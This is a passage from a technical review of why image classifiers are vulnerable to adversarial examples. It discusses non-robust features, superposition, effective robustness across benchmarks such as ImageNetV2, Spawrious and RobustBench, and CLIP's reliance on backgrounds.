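Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, pointed out that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even when no attack has altered them. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, then kept only the 18,768 training images it got wrong, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the correctly labelled test set. Wallace regards both experiments as distillation, in which one network's answers pass on information about the features it uses.

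Engstrom and colleagues replied that they do claim one network passes features to another, and that this would not help the new network on the test set if the features were useless. In their example, a network may have learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, and so label a horse on grass "frog". A new network that trains on this mistake learns the same association, which helps it recognise frogs that sit on something green. But a green background is a spurious feature, so learning from wrong labels can show that a pattern predicts the label in a dataset, but not that the pattern has anything to do with being a frog.

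### Attacks that carry no useful pattern

The relabelling experiment concerns the changes that PGD happens to find. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other successful attacks contain no useful pattern. The method attacks a network f while keeping ten similar networks, f₁ to f₁₀, on the correct answer. It looks for the δ that minimises

L(f, x + δ, target) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y)

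The loss on f falls as its prediction moves towards "frog", and the average loss on the other ten networks falls as they assign more probability to "dog". A pattern that was really characteristic of frogs would push all eleven networks towards "frog", so this search avoids such patterns.

These attacks succeeded against f 99.3% of the time under an ℓ2 budget, but only 1.7% of them also fooled a newly trained network, compared with 82.5% for ordinary PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with both kinds of attack. The rows below with ε = 0.5 are Ilyas and colleagues' results, and the others are Nakkiran's.

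| Attack used to make the training set | New network gives the correct label | New network gives the next class's label |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on a standard network, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| PGD on a robust network, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| PGD, ℓ2, ε = 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| PGD, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2, ε = 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

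Networks trained on Nakkiran's attacks learned almost nothing except the visible objects. Networks trained on ordinary PGD attacks did learn useful patterns, though how much they learned depended on the setup. Under the ℓ∞ budget, the new network's predictions matched the visible object more often than the faint patterns.

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. Each image is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule can tell black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9. Yet a ResNet18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was still robust after a single pass through the data. It probably became vulnerable because it had to bend its decision boundary sharply to fit the mislabelled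 images, which left the boundary close to the other images too.

Nakkiran also objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is too broad. For any robust feature, one can invent a function that has the same value on every natural image but a different value on images very close to them. This function counts as useful and non-robust, so every dataset has non-robust features, even the black and white squares. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition admits odd cases, such as a feature that adds a useful, robust part to a useless, fragile one. However, an attack on that feature would change only the useless part, so a network trained on the relabelled images would do badly on real ones. The actual network reached 43.7% accuracy, which is stronger evidence than the definition alone would suggest.

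Engstrom and colleagues agreed that some adversarial examples are bugs and said they had never meant to rule this out. They argued that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because networks would still rely on fragile patterns that help them classify ordinary images. They also saw support for their view in how attacks transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues had trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and the original network's attacks most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images. Nakkiran's attacks fit the same trend, since they do not transfer and networks do not learn from images altered by them.

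The relabelling result suggests a way to attack classifiers trained on outside data. Nakkiran notes that an attacker could leave every training label correct and shift each image imperceptibly towards the next class. By symmetry with the original experiment, the resulting classifier would label ordinary test images as the previous class 43.7% of the time.

### Do other training methods use the same patterns?

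All these networks learned from labelled images. Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are still useful under other training methods. They compared supervised learning with three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to produce similar summaries for two altered versions of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise.

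For each method, they trained a network on the images rebuilt from a robust guide, and another on the images rebuilt from a standard guide. They then fitted a linear classifier to the network's summaries and tested it on natural images. To allow for some methods being better than others, they divided the accuracy by what the same method achieved after training on natural images:

relative usefulness = accuracy with the chosen features / accuracy with all features

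On CIFAR-10, the lowest relative usefulness across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The two had been about equally useful under supervised learning alone, as in Ilyas and colleagues' 85.4% and 87.7%. Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features shortcuts tied to the training method. They compare these features to a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger pattern that is usually planted in the training data and can predict a label perfectly without having any meaning.

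Adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. If adversarial examples altered patterns that every good image model needs, they should have transferred better between training methods.

The gap between 0.307 and 0.791 may partly reflect how the images were made. An image rebuilt from a standard network still looks mostly like the random photograph it started as. A self-supervised method has no labels to link to the faint patterns, so it will probably learn about the visible objects, which in this dataset have no relation to the label. That would make the patterns hard to find without labels, but not useless. Even so, the result weakens the idea that non-robust features are simply facts about frogs and dogs that people cannot see, because which of these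 features a network learns depends on the task it is trained for.

### Superposition

The explanations so far concern patterns in the images, but another concerns how a network stores what it has learned. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions. If each feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activity, a layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. For the layer to hold 100 features, some of their directions must overlap.

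Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this overlap may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Let vᵢ be the direction of feature i, with length 1, and let aᵢ be how active it is. The layer's activity is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over every other feature i

The sum is the interference. The product vᵢ · vⱼ measures overlap, and is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. On natural images most features are inactive, so the interference is small, and the network can learn a threshold that ignores it. An attacker who changes each feature by δᵢ can add

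Σ δᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

to the reading. Suppose 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, and the attacker can move every feature by 0.05. Moving the target itself adds 0.05 to the reading. Moving the others adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the total is 11 times the direct effect. The advantage depends on the norm. With a fixed ℓ2 budget, which makes it costly to spread changes over many features, the best attack gains only a factor of √(1 + 100 × 0.1²), or about 1.4. In a deep network, the false readings in one layer also become inputs to the next, where they can cause more interference.

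In Tsipras and colleagues' model, small changes to many weak features also added up, but each of those features predicted the label. Under superposition, the features an attacker changes can be unrelated to the label, as long as they overlap with something that affects the network's answer.

### Evidence from toy models and ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on a small network, introduced by Elhage and colleagues in 2022, that compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and is trained to reconstruct all 100. The less often features are active, the more of them the network packs into the same space, because two rare features seldom occur together and their overlap does little harm. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks on data where between 10% and 100% of the features were active at a time, then attacked them with changes a tenth the size of an average input.

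Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. The correlation between vulnerability and the number of features per dimension was about 0.99 for the attack that Elhage and colleagues designed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that vulnerability rises more than threefold as superposition forms. The one exception was that vulnerability temporarily fell when a network stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

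Making features rarer changes the test data as well as the network, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis therefore also ran the experiment in the other direction, training networks on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs at the same levels of rarity as before. These networks were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the standard network had about twice as much average interference between features as the robust one.

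No one can yet measure the amount of superposition in a realistic network, or set it directly. For ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis instead used sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They expected a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct a layer's activity less accurately when the layer has more features in superposition. Reconstruction was better in adversarially trained ResNet18s than in standard ones, and better still in those trained against larger attacks. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes a layer's activity vary in fewer ways, which would make it easier to reconstruct however much the features overlap.

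Attacked images also activated more of the autoencoder's features. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while a weaker, single-step attack raised it only to 128. This fits the idea that strong attacks work by activating many overlapping features at once, but it does not show that those features caused the errors.

Other evidence conflicts with the claim that robustness requires less superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* uses a different measure, the effective number of features in a network, and reports that adversarial training sometimes increased this number while improving robustness. Whether the number rose or fell depended on how complex the task was and how much capacity the network had.

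### From correlations in the data to directions of attack

Gorton and Lewis's toy network reconstructs its inputs rather than classifying them. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues studied a classification task in which each input lists the amount of evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. Because they could recompute the correct class after an attack, they could tell whether the attack had fooled the network or had really changed the input's class.

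A case with four classes and two dimensions shows how an attack works. Suppose the network stores "truck" and "ship" as opposite directions along one axis, and "car" and "horse" as opposite directions along another. An input has evidence of 1.0 for truck, 0.8 for car, 0.2 for ship and 0.2 for horse. The network's score for truck is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, and its score for car is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so it correctly answers "truck". Now an attacker changes each number by 0.06, lowering truck and horse and raising car and ship:

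| | Truck | Car | Ship | Horse | Truck score | Car score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| After the attack | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The network switches to "car", although truck still has the most evidence. If the network had stored all four classes separately, the attacker would have had to change the evidence for truck and car by more than 0.1 each, and then car would have had the most evidence.

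Stevinson and colleagues derived the best attack for any network of this linear type. If W is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_car and w_truck are the directions from which the network reads the two scores, then the best change under an ℓ2 budget is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_car − w_truck)

The changes that PGD found closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (identical directions score 1 and random ones about 0). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that the formula alone does not point to superposition as the cause, because it also holds for linear networks without any overlap. A better test gave the network as many dimensions as classes. The network then stored the classes separately, and 1,000 attempted attacks at every budget all failed.

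The correlations in the training data influenced which classes overlapped. When the evidence for different classes varied independently, networks that started from different random weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When the evidence for certain pairs of classes often occurred together, 33% of attacks transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arranged the classes in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. Attacks can therefore transfer because networks learned from similar data, even if the attacks contain no pattern that predicts the label.

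Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, a common design for image networks, with a narrow layer inserted before the output. For each class except the original and the target, they compared how strongly an attack pushed the image towards that class with the push predicted from overlaps in the final layer. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network was a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. Without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

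These measurements cover overlaps only in the final layer, where the features are the classes themselves, so they provide little evidence about earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability but not necessary for it, and that it may matter most in networks with little spare capacity.

### Which features does adversarial training drop?

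In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect superposition with Ilyas and colleagues' distinction between robust and non-robust features. The experiment used the same toy network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but multiplied 30 features by 6 to represent robust features and the other 70 by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones. After adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of feature rarity tested. At two of those levels, a network from standard training kept all 100. Elimadi argues that adversarial training discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces superposition.

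The match is exact, but the design made it likely. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input size, or roughly 1 with these settings. A weak feature is never larger than 0.2, so an attack could easily overwhelm it, while ignoring it adds very little to the network's error. The toy network also has no labels, so "non-robust" here means only that a feature is weak, not that an attack can reverse its correlation with a label. The experiment shows how the two explanations could fit together, but not that they do in an image classifier.

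### Do the explanations compete?

The two explanations mostly describe different stages of the same process. Ilyas and colleagues explain why a network learns fragile patterns from its data, and the work on superposition explains how storing patterns so that they overlap can make the network's answers fragile. The two are formally compatible because a reading distorted by interference between patterns is still a function from an image to a number, so it can be a non-robust feature. Stevinson and colleagues add that the same pattern could be robust in a network that stores it separately but fragile in one where it overlaps with others.

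Each cause can also act alone. Tsipras and colleagues' linear classifier is vulnerable because its weak features predict the label, and it has no hidden layer in which to superpose features. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, all the evidence is genuine, and compression causes the vulnerability. The black and white squares have only one simple pattern to learn, and a classifier becomes vulnerable by fitting wrong labels.

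The explanations disagree about why networks can learn from relabelled attacks. If PGD turned a dog into a "frog" only by changing unrelated features that happen to overlap with "frog", a new network would learn to connect those features with frogs, which should not help it recognise real ones. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the attacks contain overlapping combinations of features that are useful in themselves, but they did not test this. Overlaps shared between networks can explain why an attack fools a second network, but not why training on attacks teaches a network to recognise unaltered frogs. At least part of the change has to resemble something in photographs of frogs for that to happen. Nakkiran's view that PGD exploits both real patterns and quirks of the network seems to fit the results best.

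### Are non-robust features spurious?

None of these findings justifies treating "non-robust" and "spurious" as synonyms. Ilyas and colleagues showed that non-robust features predict the label on test images from the same source as the training images, but both core and spurious features would do that. They also tried CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images that differs slightly from the original. The network trained on the fixed-order labels scored 44% there, about the same as on the original test set, so the patterns it had learned still worked under at least a mild distribution shift. Changing the cameras, file formats or backgrounds would be a harder test.

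"Shortcut" usually means a spurious feature, which stops predicting the label when the data change, but Li and colleagues use the word differently. They changed the training method, and a pattern that only supervised networks learn could still be a reliable sign of a frog. The quirks that Nakkiran's attacks exploit are not spurious features, because they do not predict the label even in the training data.

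Superposition further separates adversarial vulnerability from spurious correlations. In the truck example, the evidence for "horse" is a good sign of a horse, and it affects the choice between truck and car only because of how the network stores it. Removing a spurious correlation from the training data might change which features overlap, and so which attacks work, but the superposition experiments did not include a spurious feature such as a background. Elimadi's toy network dropped features because they were weak, and nothing in its training distinguished core features from spurious ones. If image classifiers behave the same way, adversarial training would remove weak features of both kinds and keep prominent spurious ones, such as the ocean behind a bird.

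## Do classifiers that pass one robustness benchmark pass the others?

If adversarial vulnerability and reliance on spurious correlations have the same cause, classifiers that resist attacks should also tend to stay accurate when a spurious correlation no longer holds. Researchers can check this without knowing what happens inside a network, by giving many classifiers the same tests and seeing whether the same ones do well on each.

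### What each benchmark changes

| Benchmark | What the classifier meets |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet test images with added noise, blur, fog, snow or heavy compression |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set |
| ObjectNet | Everyday objects in unusual places and poses, such as a chair lying on its side |
| ImageNet-9 | Objects cut out and placed on other backgrounds |
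| ImageNet-A | Real photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified |
| WILDS | Data from real applications, with new hospitals, cameras or years |
| Spawrious | Generated pictures of dogs, with the backgrounds switched between breeds |
| RobustBench | Test images that an attacker has altered within a fixed budget |

The first five benchmarks draw on ImageNet's categories, so researchers can run an ImageNet classifier through them without retraining it. Of these five, ImageNet-9 tests background reliance most directly. In one version, each object is pasted onto a background from the same class, and in another, onto a background from a random class. Both versions contain the same traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much a classifier depends on the background.

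RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers trained to resist attacks. It scores them with AutoAttack, which counts a prediction as robust only if none of four attacks changes it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the attacks: two variants of PGD, one that looks for the nearest point at which the prediction changes, and Square Attack, which tries random square patches without using a gradient. The mix matters because some defences only make the gradient useless, which stops PGD without making the network harder to fool.

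A fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses, so *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the ranking, invites outsiders to try attacks designed for a particular defence. One such attack cut the score of a defence called MeanSparse from 75.28% to 73.10%, and it lost first place.

### Taori and colleagues' comparison of 204 classifiers

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The classifiers included 78 with standard training, 86 with a measure meant to make them robust, such as adversarial training or special data augmentation, and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. The conditions included synthetic shifts, which alter existing pictures, and natural shifts, which use unmodified photographs. Among the synthetic shifts were 38 corruptions and several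 PGD attacks.

Comparing raw scores would have been misleading, because a classifier that is better at recognising objects usually does better on every test. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β to the standard classifiers, which predicts accuracy on the shifted test set from accuracy on the ordinary one. The effective robustness of a classifier f is how far it lies above that curve:

ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(ordinary accuracy of f)

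Suppose standard classifiers with 80% ordinary accuracy typically score 70% on the shifted set, and those with 90% typically score 82%. A classifier with 80% ordinary accuracy and 75% shifted accuracy then has an effective robustness of +5 points. One with 90% ordinary accuracy and 76% shifted accuracy has an effective robustness of −6 points, although its shifted accuracy is higher.

Among standard classifiers, ordinary accuracy accounted for almost all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Most measures meant to improve robustness left accuracy on these datasets about where ordinary accuracy predicted. The main exceptions were some classifiers trained on much more data, but even these gained little. The best of them reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. One classifier trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than its ordinary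 accuracy predicted.

Taori and colleagues checked whether robustness to synthetic changes predicts robustness to natural ones. Among the non-standard classifiers, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. A classifier's score under attack was therefore almost useless for predicting how it would do on newly collected photographs.

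There are two reasons not to read too much into the correlation of −0.05. First, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 hardly varied, so it could have correlated strongly with another measure only by luck. This probably doesn't fully explain the low correlation, since the other natural shifts gave similar results. Second, ImageNetV2 does not deliberately break any spurious correlation. It differs from the original test set in many small ways that nobody has fully described.

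*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) tests spurious features more closely. It ranks the images in each class by how strongly they show the class's usual spurious features. It then applies the same idea of effective robustness to 89 classifiers, comparing their accuracy on the images where those features are strongest and weakest. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest effective robustness of any type, in line with Moayeri and colleagues' results on backgrounds. The classifiers also tended to struggle with the same classes. The correlation between two classifiers' accuracy gaps across classes averaged 0.69, which suggests that much of the problem comes from their shared data.

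Adversarial training did help with some natural shifts. In one test, Taori and colleagues used neighbouring video frames, which look alike to people but often receive different labels from a classifier. Adversarially trained classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one such set. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, one of them reached 22.7 points. The differences between neighbouring frames are small, like the changes made in an attack. A drawing keeps an object's shape but loses most of its texture, which adversarially trained networks depend on less. The benefit seems to appear where the shift resembles the changes used in training or removes the fragile cues.

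ImageNet-A is hard mainly because of how its images were selected. They are images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and they are difficult mostly for similar classifiers. Classifiers less accurate than that ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point of ordinary accuracy brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, examined the link with ordinary accuracy more widely, using over 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its ordinary accuracy after converting both to a probit scale, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), on which 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On many datasets the points fell almost exactly on a straight line:

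Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a·Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

For instance, with a = 0.7 and b = 0, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy scores 82% after the shift, a model with 95% scores 87.5%, and a model with 99% scores 95%.

For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newer version of it, the line relating accuracy on the original and new test sets explained 99.7% of the variation. It explained 98.4% on a WILDS dataset of satellite images, with training images from 2002 to 2013 and test images from 2016 to 2018. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as deep networks. Training for longer or on more data of the same kind raised a model's accuracy on both test sets but kept it on the line.

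A simple model accounts for the pattern. The label y is +1 or −1, and the inputs for each label follow a normal distribution with mean μy and standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. After the shift, the mean becomes αμ + βΔ and the standard deviation becomes γσ, where Δ is a direction of length 1 and β here is just a number that sets the size of the shift. A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of the inputs. If its weights θ also have length 1, its accuracies are

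before: Φ( θ·μ / σ )

after: Φ( (α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / γσ )

In many dimensions, a random Δ is nearly perpendicular to θ, so θ·Δ is close to zero. The remaining terms give a straight line on the probit scale, with slope α/γ.

The result changes if someone chooses Δ instead of drawing it at random. With α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1, σ = 0.25 and d = 100,000, a random shift lowers a classifier's accuracy from 95% to about 87.5%. A shift of the same size in the direction −θ makes θ·Δ equal to −1 and lowers accuracy to about 20%. Another classifier with the same ordinary accuracy but different weights would lose less accuracy under that shift. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor guide to robust accuracy, as Miller and colleagues point out.

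Spurious correlations can break the assumption that shifts are random, even without an attacker. If a classifier learned to rely on the background, and waterbirds now appear against bamboo forest, the shift lies along a direction that the classifier uses.

### Where the line breaks

The clearest real-world example in Miller and colleagues' data is Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue samples. Models must detect tumours in samples from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training set, and hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Strong data augmentation reduced this spread but did not eliminate it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make accuracy on the original hospitals a better predictor of accuracy on the new one.

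The relationship can even reverse, so that the classifier with the better ordinary score is the worse choice. On test images with the same proportions as Waterbirds, a classifier that uses only the background would score 95%, while one that uses only the bird and classifies 93% of birds correctly on any background would score slightly less. If every waterbird were instead shown on land and every landbird on water, the first would score 0% and the second would still score 93%.

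Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that wrong training labels can also produce a negative relationship when the data has many nuisance features, which have no bearing on the label. Spurious features can worsen this problem by overshadowing the core ones. For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error after the shift and showed what conditions on the label noise and nuisance features make that bound large.

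*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) is designed so that a classifier can score well on images like its training data but poorly when the backgrounds change. It contains 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, all made with an image generator. In one version, 97% of the bulldogs in the first training set and 87% of those in the second are in a desert, and the rest are on a beach. At test time every bulldog is on dirt, a background that appeared only with Labradors in training. In harder versions, groups of breeds swap groups of backgrounds. For example, bulldogs and dachshunds might appear only on beaches and snow in training, and only in deserts and mountains at test time, where the Labradors and corgis were in training.

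Every training method that Lynch and colleagues tried reached 98–99% accuracy on ordinary test images, so ordinary accuracy could not have distinguished between them. After the exchange, a ResNet50 from standard training averaged 70.2% across the six versions, and the best method averaged 77.5%.

Even two tests of reliance on spurious correlations may disagree. Group DRO, which minimises the worst group's loss, reached 90.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but only 60.9% accuracy on the hardest Spawrious test in which groups of dog breeds swap backgrounds. The measures and the number of classes differ, so the 30-point gap is only a rough comparison. A plausible reason for the gap is that Waterbirds contains a few training images that break the correlation, which group DRO can give more weight, while these Spawrious tests have no such images in their training data.

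In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) describe a related limit, that group DRO has no direct control over performance on a group that nobody listed beforehand. They proved that every population contains at least one group for which, if it is omitted, either standard training is already a best solution for the remaining groups, or some best solution for them does worse than standard training on the omitted group. This does not mean that every unlisted group suffers. In their tests on heart patients' records, without group information, invariant risk minimisation had a worst-group accuracy of 89.9%, compared with 93.3% for standard training.

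### What a correlation between benchmarks can show

If scores on two benchmarks depended only on ordinary accuracy, they would rise together almost perfectly across classifiers whose ordinary accuracy ranges from 60% to 85%, even if the failures they measure had separate causes. Taori and colleagues removed this effect by subtracting the score expected from each classifier's ordinary accuracy.

Adversarial training creates the opposite problem, because it usually lowers ordinary accuracy, which can hide a real benefit. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with standard networks of the same design and found that their ordinary accuracy was 8.5 points lower on average. In Taori and colleagues' video test, adversarially trained classifiers were more accurate on the worst frames than their ordinary accuracy predicted. But the ResNet-50s among them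 were still 8.5 points less accurate on those frames, on average, than the same network without adversarial training.

Even after controlling for accuracy, a correlation between two robustness scores does not reveal its cause. The scores may rise together because the classifiers that do well on both had more varied training data. A correlation near zero does not rule out a common cause either. Almost all of the 204 classifiers were trained to lower their average loss on labelled images. If that objective produces both weaknesses in all of them, the cause barely varies among them, and comparing them cannot detect it. A defence may also remove one weakness and leave the other, even if both have the same cause.

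The comparison does count against inferring from a common cause that a classifier with a good score under attack will behave well in a new setting. It also counts against the claim by Ye and colleagues that heavy reliance on spurious correlations is a major cause of both problems. If that were generally true, we would expect the classifiers that best resist attacks to rely less on spurious features, but in *Spuriosity Rankings* the adversarially trained ones did worst. An experiment that changes a network's reliance on one feature and keeps everything else fixed would be stronger evidence than any benchmark ranking.

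### Robust accuracy in 2026

In RobustBench's tests on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' original adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 44.0%. The best result on the ranking is now 73.7%. The table gives the leading classifier on each dataset, with budgets in the ℓ∞ norm. The last column gives Bunzel's figures for the average loss of ordinary accuracy in adversarially trained networks, counting only those with a standard counterpart of identical design.

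| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 73.7% | 93.7% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8/255 | 42.7% | 75.2% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 8.5 points |

For comparison, a standard network on CIFAR-10 has 94.8% ordinary accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The ImageNet figure may be a little high. It is for a MeanSparse network and was measured only with AutoAttack, and attacks designed for MeanSparse lowered its scores on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rankings.

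Much of the progress came from computing power and from extra training images made by image generators. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) holds the CIFAR-10 record, with a large network trained on 500 million samples. It also found that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its computing budget. A network with 79 million parameters scored about a point higher with less than a third of the computation, so some of the earlier shortfall came from inefficient training.

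In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) estimated how performance grows with computation and found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves standard training. They also found some of the leading results hard to reproduce exactly. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reviews such studies and reports their conclusion that scale alone does not fully solve the problem of adversarial robustness for image classifiers.

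The newest entries in the CIFAR-10 ranking date from 2024, but work has continued. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) used a diffusion model's internal representations as an additional guide during adversarial training, which raised both ordinary and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

High robust accuracy does not mean that a classifier draws the line between categories where people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four robust ImageNet classifiers, the best of which kept 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. The researchers searched an image generator's inputs for pictures that two of the classifiers confidently labeled differently, for example one as "lion" and the other as "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for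 a share of the 1,008 pictures.

The four classifiers each matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. Their average had to be about 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers compared on each picture can agree with a given person. The result does show that no classifier did much better than its rivals. A fairer measure is how often 17 other robust classifiers, which had no part in making the pictures, agreed with people. They did so 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures are unusual by design, so these figures are weak evidence of how often such disagreements occur on ordinary photographs.

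### Backgrounds, scale and CLIP

CLIP and similar models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, so they might have seen most objects in enough settings to ignore the background. Early results were mixed. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, CLIP models were at the opposite end of the scale from the adversarially trained ResNets, but their effective robustness dropped when researchers fitted a final layer to ImageNet. On Waterbirds, *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. A related model was less sensitive to the background even though it was trained on 12 million pictures, compared with CLIP's 400 million, so the amount of data was not the deciding factor.

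CounterAnimal is a newer test designed to be difficult for CLIP. It divides real photographs of animals into those with a common background, such as a polar bear on snow, and those with an uncommon one, such as a polar bear on grass. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that every CLIP model in the original comparison lost more than five points of accuracy on the uncommon backgrounds.

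The background may not explain the whole difference. For two of the larger models, the gap stayed at about 10 and 6 points with or without a masking method that separated the animal from its surroundings. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by covering parts of each picture and tracking how the prediction changed. It attributes much of the loss to unfamiliar viewpoints, differences in how large the animal appears and confusion between similar species. A polar bear photographed on grass may also be further away or facing another direction. To separate these influences, the paper introduced COVAR, a benchmark that varies them systematically for each kind of object, and tested 18 versions of CLIP on it.

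The same caution applies to older natural benchmarks. A drop in accuracy on photographs with unusual backgrounds shows that something about those photographs is difficult, but only a comparison that changes the background alone can show that the background caused the drop. ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds provide that comparison, though their pictures are less natural.

Larger versions of CLIP seem to be less easily misled. *From What to How* (2025) searched CLIP's internal components for ones that contributed more than expected to confident predictions, and found over 220 failures. Some involved spurious visual cues, and others involved words written in the picture or ambiguous class names, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. CLIP resisted spurious cues better than linear classifiers did, but handled text and ambiguity much worse. Larger versions were consistently better at telling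 real members of a class from misleading pictures. But Zaazou and Thomas's near-chance worst-group results on Waterbirds show that the problem remained in 2026.

Both gaps have narrowed, though mostly through different methods: adversarial training with generated images for one, and larger models trained on captioned pictures for the other. A few projects have combined the two. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) trained a version of CLIP against attacks from the start, whereas earlier work had added a short period of adversarial training at the end. The resulting model was much more robust and could still classify pictures without training on the task. LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures, also became more robust when it used this version of CLIP to process them.

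Robustness to attack still does not seem to bring robustness to natural variation. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models on classifying images, marking out objects in them and answering questions about them, using natural but difficult images. In most cases, a version of CLIP hardened against attacks did worse than ordinary CLIP. Some of that deficit may come from lower accuracy on ordinary images, as it did for the ResNet-50s on video frames, but there would still be reason to prefer ordinary CLIP for unusual photographs.

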